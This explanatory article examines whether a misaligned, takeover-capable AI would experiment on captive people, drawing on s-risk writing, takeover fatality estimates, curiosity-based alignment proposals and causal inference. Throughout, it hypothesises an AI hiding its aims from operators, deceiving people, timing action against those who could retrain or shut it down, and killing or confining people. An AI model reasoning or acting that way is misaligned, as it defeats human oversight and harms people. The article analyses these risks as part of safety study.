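# Experiments on living people by a misaligned AI

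## The question and who has raised it

Experiments on living people by a misaligned AI are a hypothetical harm from artificial intelligence (AI) that a few writers have discussed, mostly in passing, for more than a decade. In the scenario, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything escapes its makers' control and takes power. It neither hates people nor cares about them, but it lacks some information about them, such as how an infection moves through the human body or what a frightened person will do. To find out, it confines some people, then infects, drugs or deceives them and records the results.

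The question is whether an AI indifferent to people would find captives worth keeping for experiments when it could instead read what people have already written, build a model, or do without the answer. No AI system has ever had enough power to face that choice.

### The terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeover is the point at which an AI holds power that people can no longer take back. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a narrower definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), where he roughly forecasts what would follow a takeover. He counts only AIs that seize effectively all power, and excludes those that gain it through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

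An agent holds a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. A scientist who infects mice with tuberculosis wants to find a drug that works, not to make mice sick. An indifferent AI that experimented on people would likewise want the results and not their pain. The scenario therefore depends less on the AI's exact values than one might expect, because AIs with very different terminal goals could all have some use for facts about people. Anthony DiGiovanni makes the general point in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that an AI would be willing to create large amounts of suffering if this served its goals, even if it didn't want the suffering for its own sake.

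Much of the relevant discussion is about suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define these as risks of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. Tobias Baumann, in *A typology of s-risks* (2018, updated 2022), does not count even factory farming, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. A laboratory with ten thousand captives would be an atrocity but would fall far below that threshold. An s-risk also does not require living humans. The LessWrong page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. Experiments on captives and s-risks overlap, but an estimate of how likely one is is little guide to the likelihood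 of the other.

Writers on the subject also tend to conflate three activities that do different kinds of harm to different people. The first is observation, or learning from what happens without changing it. An AI that reads hospital records, or leaves a town alone and films it for twenty years, is observing. The people in that town may have lost their freedom, but the AI isn't doing anything to them to see what happens.

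In an experiment, the experimenter deliberately changes one thing and looks for the effect. A captive experiment is a physical experiment on a living person who has not consented and cannot leave. Experiments on simulated people also involve intervention, but they happen inside a computer and have a victim only if the simulated person can feel something. An argument that a superintelligence would want to watch or model people does not establish that it would physically experiment on them.

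### How the idea came up

The idea first circulated as a reason for hope. Some time before 2014, Kaj Sotala was collecting material for a survey of proposals about AI risk, and one of his categories was "They Will Need Us": claims that an AI would preserve people because destroying them would mean losing something irreplaceable. The category was nearly empty, so he asked the readers of LessWrong for more examples in a thread titled *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*. One reader offered a scientific motive. Many superintelligences, he argued, would study their own origins intensely, in order to predict what kinds of aliens they might one day meet, and so would keep humans as objects of study. He thought this held even for an AI that wanted nothing except more gold atoms. (Elon Musk has since voiced a related hope about a curious AI.)

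The replies made the claim much less reassuring. One commenter pointed out that such a motive protects neither the quality nor the length of the subjects' lives, and that the research would bring diminishing returns. Another thought that a single generation would supply more than enough data. A third objected that keeping people would have to be more useful than anything else the AI could do with the same resources, including studying other AIs, other animals, or life forms it had designed for the purpose. One reader remarked that an AI could need humans without the outcome being good for them. The original claim also confused preserved history, simulated history and preserved people, as described above.

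Brian Tomasik wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) that a rogue AI in control of Earth might not share the human concern to prevent suffering in less powerful creatures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI might create conscious simulations, study them and then destroy them. Sotala and Gloor discussed this possibility in 2017 and noted that earlier work had mostly treated extinction as the worst case.

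Baumann classifies suffering as "agential" if someone intends it, "natural" if it arises without any powerful agent, and "incidental" if it is a by-product of an efficient route to some other goal. The incidental kind includes suffering that is "instrumental for information gain". He reasons that experiments on sentient creatures can be useful to science while seriously harming the creatures, and that future technology might allow such experiments on a much larger scale. His example, however, is an AI that runs many simulations to improve its knowledge of human psychology or to predict what other agents will do, not one that experiments on living captives. He also describes his scenarios as informed guesses, and warns that people tend to judge a vivid example more representative than it is. That warning applies to experiments on captives more than to most things on his list, because they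 are easy to picture and remember.

### Are captives cheap enough to be worth it?

A later argument, also from forum discussion, does concern living people. It responds to the assumption that a misaligned AI would have no reason not to kill everyone. Roughly, the argument is that keeping people alive, or keeping copies of them, would take a superintelligence almost no resources, so it would have a reason to do so if experiments on them were even slightly useful.

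Greenblatt's estimates give some support to the premise that keeping people alive would take an AI little time and few resources. He estimates that keeping them physically alive would delay its industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as scanned minds on computers might take a trillionth. These are guesses in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes", though the conclusion would still hold if he were wrong by a factor of a thousand. He adds that an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might protect nothing else, and could boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter.

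Keeping people for experiments might use only a billionth of everything the AI will ever own and still not be worth it. An AI with a question about human livers would compare using a captive with other ways of answering the same question. If stored records or cultured tissue gave the answer with a tenth of the resources, the AI would use those, however much it owned. The argument also gives the AI no reason to spare the other eight billion people if ten thousand subjects are enough.

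This argument has more force for some AIs than for others. An AI whose goal is easy to satisfy, such as guarding a single object, would have few competing uses for its resources and could do research of very little value. An AI that wants as much as possible of something would get less of it whenever it diverted resources to research. Either way, an experimenter with no interest in suffering for its own sake would cause only as much as its research required, and would stop when it could learn nothing more from its subjects. That limits the harm, but it doesn't make any single experiment less severe.

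One reply to this argument is that a superintelligence might infer so much from limited information that it would not have to gather data in the physical world in ways that harm anyone. A writer who considered the danger to people alive at the time of a takeover raised this possibility but left open how much an intelligent agent can infer. The forum post *AI Needs Us?* presents the opposite view, that there may be no shortcut to a full description of a human being, and that the only way to learn what many complex systems will do is to let them run. If so, a model of people would always leave something out, and real people would keep some value as data.

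That may be true of a complete human being, but an experimenter seldom needs to predict everything about a person. Finding out whether a vaccine raises antibodies, for example, doesn't require predicting what the patient will say. How far inference can replace experiment has to be settled question by question, and the answer may be different for a drug dose than for how people behave in a panic.

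### Why most writers expect death

Most people who write about AI risk do not expect a misaligned AI to keep captives, because they expect it to kill everyone or nearly everyone. In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy note that mere indifference to human survival could be enough for an AI to do this, and quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another.

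Greenblatt describes three ways an AI might kill large numbers of people. It might kill them to make a takeover easier or to keep power afterwards. It might kill them as a side effect of industrial growth that wrecks the climate or dismantles the planet. Or it might simply want to kill them, which he thinks unlikely. If an AI did take over, he guesses that about half of all living people would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 per cent. If the AI had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, he expects that everyone would die.

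On his account, people survive mostly because the AI cares about them a little, or because other powerful beings care and pay the AI to spare them. He does not list research as a motive for sparing people. Soares and Yudkowsky disagree with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about whether a misaligned AI would care even slightly, and the opening post of *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* describes the dispute as unresolved. But an AI that spared people out of faint concern might be reluctant to experiment on them, and it would not be the wholly indifferent AI of the scenario. The indifferent AI would have captives only if their research value alone was reason enough to keep them, or if it had not yet got round to killing them.

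On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost no problem a superintelligence faces would go better with humans involved, and that in designing an experiment people "will just slow you down". This is a persuasive argument against keeping people as colleagues, but it does not cover using them as experimental subjects. Laboratories buy rats even though rats contribute nothing to the design of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares's broader claim, that people are almost never the best means to an end, still applies to subjects, but it is weakest when the AI's question is about people.

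Another common reason is that worlds full of suffering are a tiny share of the possible outcomes. Several commenters on the forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* argue this, and add that no powerful agent is aiming for such worlds. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI would want suffering as a terminal goal. It is weaker against the idea that an AI would cause suffering through research, because an experimenter can cause suffering without aiming for it, although one of the same commenters thinks accidental suffering is unlikely too.

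Opinions differ on how likely s-risks are in general. DiGiovanni writes that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala says that some people at his research institute thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, but adds that this depends on many assumptions.

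### What there is to go on

Almost nobody has written directly about a misaligned AI experimenting on captive people. The existing discussion consists of a line in a typology, a few pages on simulated minds, and forum comments of a paragraph or two. In the forum post *How likely are s-risks (large-scale suffering outcomes)*, a user asked for published probabilities of s-risks as a whole, and one reply said there is no consensus. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, by Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), includes a table of ways AI could cause suffering, which lists "exploiting humans as resources" and killing people as material under misaligned AI, but not experimenting on them.

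Arguments of this sort can show that an indifferent investigator might experiment on living people, but they give little idea of how often one would. The best evidence on that is what human investigators did when they had prisoners or animals at their disposal, and how many of their questions scientists can now answer without either. Human scientists are an imperfect stand-in for a misaligned AI, since most of them care about their subjects to some degree and all of them live under laws, but they have faced the same practical choice many times and left records of it.

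A misaligned AI would experiment on captives only if it wanted an answer that could change what it does, had no easier way to get that answer, and had captives. The alternatives include any method that doesn't need a living captive, such as using records, volunteers, tissue or computer models. Whether a method is easier depends on the time and materials it takes and its risk of error. The AI would have no captives if the takeover left nobody alive.

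All three have to hold at the same time, but they can change independently. An AI still fighting for control might badly need to know how people will react to it and might not yet have good models of them. Later, once its control was secure and its models were much better, it could have billions of people at its mercy but few questions left that it needed living people to answer.

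## Why an AI might want to study people

An AI that did not value knowledge for its own sake would study people only if what it learned could change one of its decisions. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in a decision the value of information, and for most facts about people that value would be zero. An AI that wants gold atoms, for example, does not need to know why people cry at weddings. But it would have several reasons to learn about people. They might be able to stop it or do things for it, it could copy how their bodies work, and they are the only species known to have built an AI.

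### What the knowledge would be for

Before a takeover, people are the main obstacle to a misaligned AI because they can switch it off, retrain it or build a rival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that unchecked AI agents could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. An AI trying to bring that about would have to judge whether to act now or wait, which of its preparations its operators would notice, and whether a government would respond to a threat by giving in or by cutting the power to its data centres. Most of these questions are about how particular people would act in their jobs, and captives would be little help in answering them. A captured general knows that he is a captive, so his behaviour in a cell is a poor guide to what his colleagues will do in a command centre.

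A misaligned AI would need to predict its opponents only as long as they could harm it. That might continue for a short time after a takeover, because survivors could sabotage the long supply chains that robots depend on, or build a second AI with other goals. But if the AI could destroy a resistance movement, it would study the movement only if that were easier.

An AI could also use persuasion and deception in smaller decisions, such as what to tell an operator who has noticed something odd, or how to hire workers who don't know whom they are working for. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an AI could learn these skills from human behaviour, or they could emerge from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for succeeding at a task. Either way, the AI would have much of the skill before it had any prisoners. A chatbot with millions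 of users can also experiment without captives, by trying two wordings on its users and comparing the results. An AI would stop needing these skills once no human decision mattered to it. For example, if it had robots to do its work, it would not have to persuade people to do it.

An AI might study human biology to solve engineering problems. If it planned to weaken its opponents with a disease, it would want to know in advance how human bodies responded to it, but only until the resistance ended. Other uses could last longer. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, and an AI looking for efficient hardware might want to know how. It might also want to copy the way tissue heals, or learn whether dreams and other conscious experiences do something that its own hardware cannot. It would no longer need to study these mechanisms once it had copied them or designed something better. Much of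 this knowledge is not specific to people, since mice also heal and have efficient brains. If only human brains would do, the AI would need a small collection of them, not a population.

The longest-lasting motive is preparing to meet aliens, which a reader proposed in the LessWrong thread. He expected aliens to eventually become the biggest threat to whatever civilisation descends from ours. An AI could use what it learned from people to decide how to arm itself, how fast to expand, and whether to trade with strangers or hide from them. When someone objected that a single generation would supply enough data, he answered that billions of years was a closer estimate. He also thought human history was irreplaceable, and saw a small risk that early wars would destroy the record before anyone had copied it. He did not claim that all superintelligences, or even 99 per cent of them, would reason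 this way, and he accepted that human history would matter less once an AI had met some advanced aliens.

The commenter who predicted diminishing returns argued that each further unit of resources would teach the AI less about aliens, and less that was useful for decisions, so the research would take only a tiny share of an interstellar civilisation's resources. A tiny share of a galaxy could still support a great many captives, so this argument does little to limit their number. It is a stronger reason to doubt that the AI would want them at all. After the first few thousand subjects, each additional person would add detail only about humans, whereas the AI is uncertain about how intelligent species differ. Any aliens able to threaten a superintelligence would probably have AIs of their own, and another AI may be a closer model of those than a human is.

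### The problem of timing

An AI most needs to predict and persuade people before it takes over, when captives are hardest to get. Holding a person by force takes a building, food, and guards or robots, and the person's disappearance starts an investigation. By taking captives, an AI still hiding its aims would risk the whole takeover to study a few people, when it could learn from its users at almost no risk.

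After a takeover, an AI would have captives but would lose its main reason to study them, because what people do or believe would matter much less. Experiments on captives are likely only if, for some period, the AI both holds prisoners and faces important decisions that depend on people.

A partial or slow takeover would create such a period. An AI might control one country, or a few industrial regions, while the rest of the world still had armies and power stations. It could then test how a population responds to rationing, propaganda or a new disease on captives much like the people it was still trying to defeat. It might also act through a human government that already had prisons. This is the most worrying exception, because the AI would have both a need for the research and the opportunity to do it, and would face large decisions. It would still have reasons to hold back. News of the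 experiments might stiffen resistance elsewhere, and a slow struggle would give it more time to learn about people less conspicuously. It would also no longer need this research once the struggle ended.

An AI could still need to study people for biological engineering after a takeover, because that need does not depend on anyone resisting it. But it is hard to see why a wholly indifferent AI would, since with a whole planet's industry it could build most things without knowing how a human kidney works. An AI that deliberately keeps people alive could have more use for experiments on them. If it has promised to keep people alive, or has a distorted goal such as keeping as many human hearts beating as possible, it would have to deal with their diseases and make medical decisions for as long as they live.

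The timing problem doesn't apply to the alien case, because the need would grow after takeover, as the AI spread into space. But an AI that expected to meet its first aliens in ten million years would have no reason to rush experiments on people alive now if it could store records of them and return to the question later with better models.

The AI might still spend a long time on its research. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake, and can find it only by trying different ones. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend its first million years and one galaxy on new recipes, then switch all at once to eating the best one forever. That would be a brief research phase for the AI, but a million years is a very long time for a species used as test subjects.

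### Knowledge as a terminal goal

An AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would keep studying even when it had no practical decisions left to make. Elon Musk has proposed building such an AI. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and maximally truth-seeking. He expected it to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported him saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably not as interesting as humanity. He preferred curiosity to explicit moral rules because someone would have to choose whose morality to program in, and because he feared that a model trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite.

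Musk was still making the argument in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI would gain very few extra robots by eliminating humanity and would lose the chance to see how people develop. He also said it would be foolish to assume anyone could keep control once there was a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence. Patel objected that an AI could turn people into something more interesting than people. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, and that a few more copies of the same robot add little. When Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, Musk replied only about who would be in control. He also said that these were probabilities, not certainties.

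Elon Musk returned to the subject in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he compared people under a superintelligence to chimpanzees in a forest, whom humans mostly leave alone. In a longer Chinese rendering of the conversation, 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he adds that a curious AI would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable evolutionary specimen. Neither comparison is very reassuring, because people have caught some wild chimpanzees for laboratories, and a specimen's treatment depends on what the researcher wants to know.

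Musk has also suggested a goal that concerns people rather than knowledge. In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, he proposed that an AI could aim to maximise the total freedom of action of all humanity. 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another translation with the same main title, covers the interview. This goal would protect people better than curiosity would, since a captive has very little freedom of action. It would not protect every individual, because the total can rise while some people lose all of theirs. Confining ten thousand people would barely lower a total taken over eight billion.

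xAI has meanwhile merged with Musk's social network X and then with his rocket company SpaceX. He told Patel that its mission is to understand the universe, and that he would make sure its model, Grok, cared about expanding human civilisation. The company's safety record gives little reason to rely on this. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, writes that the people who used to make up its safety team have left, and that Musk responded by calling safety everyone's job. In If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. They take this as a sign that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, such as a love of truth.

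### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander thought Musk's plan would be bad even if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. Or it might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while keeping the other half in misery as a control group. Its interest in happy people would also fade once it understood them. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats, Alexander notes, and then gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

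He also doubted that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI might do better to dissect a few thousand of them, learn the basic principles and then run many simulations. The simulated people could be crude if that saved computing power, like the citizens in the video game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and experiment on the copies. Eventually it would lose interest in intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

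Alexander is partly joking, and he gives no basis for "a few thousand". But he describes a plausible sequence in which a curious AI runs physical experiments on a small part of the population early on, then stops when a model becomes a more efficient way to learn. That would take far fewer victims than the control group. Both proposals come from the same essay, so the word "curious" alone tells us little about how many people an AI would experiment on. He also objects that if an AI that follows orders starts vivisecting people, its owner can tell it to stop, whereas an AI whose highest goal is curiosity has no reason to listen.

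Curiosity could also go wrong in less obvious ways. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to locate. An AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than people by some mathematical definitions.

### Agents defined by the search for knowledge

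Computer scientists had already run into the problem of noise when they tried to define a knowledge-seeking agent exactly. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher or rewards and whose only goal is to explore its whole world optimally. The agent is related to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that acts to collect as much reward as possible.

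Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the agent this utility function:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent starts with all the computer programs that might be producing its observations, each weighted by its probability, and ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that h has not ruled out. The agent chooses actions to make ρ(h) as small as it can a fixed number of steps in the future.

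Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent has eight equally likely theories of how a drug acts on the human body, each with weight 1/8. Watching people who never take the drug rules out none of them, so their total weight stays at 1 and the utility at −1. If the agent gives the drug to one person and each theory predicts a different result, the result rules out seven. The total falls to 1/8 and the utility rises to −1/8, regardless of what happens to the person.

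Ring and Orseau also imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that wants rewards would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, and an agent that wants to make correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because made-up observations would not help it rule out any possibilities about the outside world. Such an AI would prefer real results about people to invented ones, if it could get them.

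Noise is a problem for this kind of agent because, by its own measure, it learns most from whatever it is least able to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both distinguish two versions of the agent. In the 2015 paper, the first version maximises entropy, which is roughly how surprising its observations are. This is the expected value of −log ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's mixture of possible worlds assigns to the history h. A fair coin gives this agent one bit of entropy at every toss, even after it knows that the coin is fair.

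The other version maximises the information it expects to gain about which world it is in. The gain is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all the worlds it considers possible, where p is the probability it gave a world at the start and q is the probability it gives that world now. Tosses of a coin it knows to be fair do not change its beliefs, so it gains nothing from them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two versions coincide in worlds without chance.

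*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that its information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. It also shows that the agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An agent with this last ability would not have to infect everyone or try every dose to know what would happen if it did. Its interest in any one question about people would fade as its beliefs settled. It would also have some reason not to destroy people before it had learned from them, since that would prevent experiments it might still want to run.

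On the other hand, it would never know enough for its purposes. Agents like this don't have to balance exploring against using what they have found, so they can spend all their effort on exploring. People would be only one possible subject among everything that might be informative, including stars, bacteria and the agent's own physics experiments, and the formula doesn't favor them. This is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. A real system would use shortcuts, and might be curious about something its designers had not foreseen.

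An AI could also want to understand the world without wanting to gather new facts about it. In a forum comment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes an AI that aims to model the world as well as possible, like a pure scientist, but does not try to learn more through experiments. He and his co-authors later proposed a similar "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes without acting in the world. Such a system could value truth above everything and still have no motive to take captives. Musk asks for an AI that is both truthful and curious, but only curiosity would give it a reason to experiment.

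### Whether a superintelligence would be curious

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that doesn't start with curiosity as a goal is unlikely to acquire it. People investigate odd things partly because they enjoy it. A mind without that pleasure could notice that odd things sometimes turn out to be useful, and set aside some effort for checking them based on how valuable the information was likely to be. In If Anyone Builds It, their examples are a strange squawking in the bathroom, which such a mind would always look into, and a discoloured patch of ground, which it would dig up only if digging took little effort. They expect these calculations to work better than curiosity, because a superintelligence could update them much faster than evolution can change an instinct.

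Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would not choose to become curious. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes could foresee that a curious version of itself would spend resources on puzzles instead of cubes, so it would refuse the change. Even an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome the most likely but not certain, and they allow that language models might come to value useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. If they are right about most AIs, then most would have only practical reasons to study people, and the problem of timing would fully apply to those AIs.

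Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would be the best thing for even a curious AI to study, just as they doubt that people are the best means to most other ends. If Anyone Builds It argues that a superintelligence that wanted diverse advice could design a wide range of AI minds, which could be far more diverse than humans and use much less energy. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds an AI could build and examine would not be human. Against Musk's plan, they argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

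That last argument does not rule out captives, who are not free and need not be happy or healthy. The point about designing other minds counts against captivity, since an AI that can build a mind to suit its question has less need to capture people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, but they expect that the result would probably be horrible. Such an AI would have to value learning for its own sake and be curious about people in particular. The most likely source of both traits is its training data, because language models learn from text written by people, who are mostly curious about one another.

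## What an experiment shows that observation cannot

An AI that wanted facts about people would start with existing records. Hospitals, phones and shops hold data on billions of people, which an AI could read without confining anyone. It would have a reason to experiment only on questions the records left open. Some questions would stay open however many records the AI had and however intelligent it was, because the records are consistent with more than one answer.

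### A drug that seems to kill

Suppose doctors at a hospital gave a new drug to 1,000 patients and withheld it from 1,000 others with the same disease. They gave it mostly to the sickest, so 800 of the treated patients had severe cases and 200 had mild ones. Among the untreated patients, 200 had severe cases and 800 had mild ones.

| | Severe cases | Severe cases who survived | Mild cases | Mild cases who survived | All survivors |
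|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 190 (95%) | 590 (59%) |
| Untreated | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 720 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

The drug helped both kinds of patient, but 59 per cent of patients survived with it and 80 per cent without it. This happened because the treated group contained four times as many people who were likely to die anyway. From the totals alone, the drug appears to kill about one patient in five.

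Severity is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Anyone who knew how ill each patient was could correct for it. Half of the 2,000 patients were severe cases, so a fair comparison gives severe and mild cases equal weight in both groups. Survival is then 72.5 per cent with the drug (the average of 50 and 95) and 65 per cent without it (the average of 40 and 90), so the drug saves seven or eight patients in every hundred.

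If nobody recorded severity, this correction is impossible, and more records of the same kind do not help. With a million patients instead of 2,000, an analyst would know the two figures, 59 and 80, more precisely and become more confident in the wrong conclusion. A superintelligence might suspect that the doctors had tended to give the drug to the sickest patients, but the totals are just as consistent with a drug that kills.

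An experimenter could solve the problem by tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug. Each group would then have about 500 severe and 500 mild cases, and the totals would come out near 72.5 and 65 per cent even if nobody had thought about severity. The coin toss also tends to balance age, diet and anything else the experimenter has overlooked, because nothing about a patient can influence how the coin lands.

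Control over who gets which treatment is the core of an experiment. Volunteers who agree to be assigned by coin toss give the same protection against confounding as captives. Captives would add something only if no volunteer would accept the treatment, or if the experimenter could not let the subjects know what it was doing.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels formally and proves that they are distinct.

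Seeing covers questions such as how likely patients who happened to get the drug are to survive. This is P(y | x), where x is the drug and y is survival, and in the hospital above it is 0.59. Doing concerns how likely survival would be if someone gave every patient the drug, whatever their condition. This is P(y | do(x)), and here it is 0.725. Imagining concerns how a case would have gone if something had been different. An example is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that a patient who did not get the drug (x′) and died (y′) would have survived with it.

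Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which observation makes a drug look helpful but an experiment would show that giving it to everyone does harm. A quarter of their imaginary patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. Among patients who got the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who did not, because doctors mostly chose patients it would help, and about three-quarters of those treated were resistant. But if a health official forced the drug on everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, against 40 per cent if nobody took it. An AI that wanted to keep a population alive would kill people if it relied on the observed survival rates and gave everyone the drug.

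The causal hierarchy theorem gives the general result that, for almost any system of causes and effects, knowing every fact about seeing leaves some questions about doing open, and knowing every fact about doing leaves some questions about imagining open. Seeing settles doing in the true model if every model that agrees with it on all facts about seeing also agrees with it on all facts about doing. The definition for doing and imagining is the same, one level up. The models in which either level settles the one above it form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero chance of being one of them.

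*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves the stronger result that observational data never fully determine the effects of interventions without assumptions from outside the data.

A small example from Bareinboim and colleagues makes it easier to see why. Suppose that half of all patients get a drug, and that half of them recover whether they get it or not. In one possible world the drug does nothing. In another there are four kinds of patient in equal numbers:

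- patients who always recover, and get the drug
- patients who always recover, and don't get it
- patients who never recover, and get the drug
- patients who would recover only with the drug, and don't get it

The two worlds produce the same records in the same proportions, but giving the drug to everyone would leave recovery at one half in the first and raise it to three-quarters in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of such data or computing power can tell the worlds apart, because the records do not show how they differ. An experimenter who gave the drug to a few dozen people at random would probably see the difference.

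Experiments alone cannot show what would have happened to the same subjects without the intervention, just as observation alone cannot show what an intervention would do. Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that nobody can take subjects who had a drug and run the experiment on them again without it. An AI holding people captive would still face this limit, though an identical copy of the subject would remove it.

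Some counterfactual questions can be answered for groups. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes one of them, the effect of an action among people who actually received a different one. If severity was the only confounder in the hospital, 86 per cent of the untreated patients would have survived with the drug, instead of 80 per cent, and 50 per cent of the treated patients would have survived without it, instead of 59 per cent. An AI deciding what to do to a large number of people would seldom need to know more than this, such as what would have happened to one particular patient under a different treatment.

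### Getting causes without an experiment

The theorem rules out learning everything about causes from records alone, but not learning about them from records combined with some knowledge of how the records came about. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it to mean that such inference is impossible in general. Bareinboim (2025) describes a procedure for working out whether a given set of assumptions and data is enough to answer a given question. The assumptions often take the form of a diagram with arrows showing which things may affect which others. In the hospital, it would be enough to assume that severity was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival, provided somebody had recorded severity.

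A superintelligence would also have the results of past experiments to read, as well as passive observations. Medical journals contain the results of a very large number of randomised trials, and psychologists have published experiments for more than a century. These results show the effects of interventions, so the theorem gives an AI no reason to repeat an experiment that people have already run well. The theorem matters for new drugs, new diseases and combinations that nobody has tried.

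Sometimes chance or accident divides people into groups much as an experimenter would, which researchers call a natural experiment. In London in the 1850s, two companies piped water to houses in the same streets. One had moved its intake up the Thames, above most of the city's sewage, and the other had not. The physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among their customers and found far more in the houses with the dirtier water. Neighbours were otherwise much alike, and few had chosen their supplier with cholera in mind, so the comparison was almost as good as if a coin toss had assigned the suppliers. Researchers have also used draft lotteries, sudden changes in the law and arbitrary cut-offs for school admission as natural experiments.

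The chance event does not have to decide every patient's treatment. Suppose a late delivery stopped the drug from reaching some hospitals, and 40 in every 100 patients there went without it when they would otherwise have had it. If the delay affected severe and mild cases equally, survival in those hospitals would be three percentage points lower than elsewhere. Dividing 3 by 0.4 gives 7.5 points, which is the true average effect of the drug. The calculation needs no record of severity, because the delay was unrelated to how ill the patients were.

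Inherited gene variants can act as a lottery too, because a child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random. Many people in East Asia carry a variant that makes alcohol unpleasant, so they drink less. Ordinary comparisons of drinkers and abstainers are hard to trust, since drinkers also tend to smoke more and some abstainers gave up because they were ill. Comparing people with and without the variant avoids much of this problem, because an illness in middle age cannot change the genes someone was born with. Geneticists call the method Mendelian randomisation.

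The method fails if the variant affects health in some way other than through alcohol, or if it is more common in regions that differ in other respects. It also measures the effect of drinking a little less for a lifetime, which may differ from the effect of stopping at fifty. But it needs only genetic data and health records, so no one has to run an experiment. An AI with access to the records of billions of people could search for far more of these natural experiments than human researchers have had time to look for. Its main difficulty would be that natural experiments exist for only some questions, and no inherited variant can show the effects of a virus that does not exist yet.

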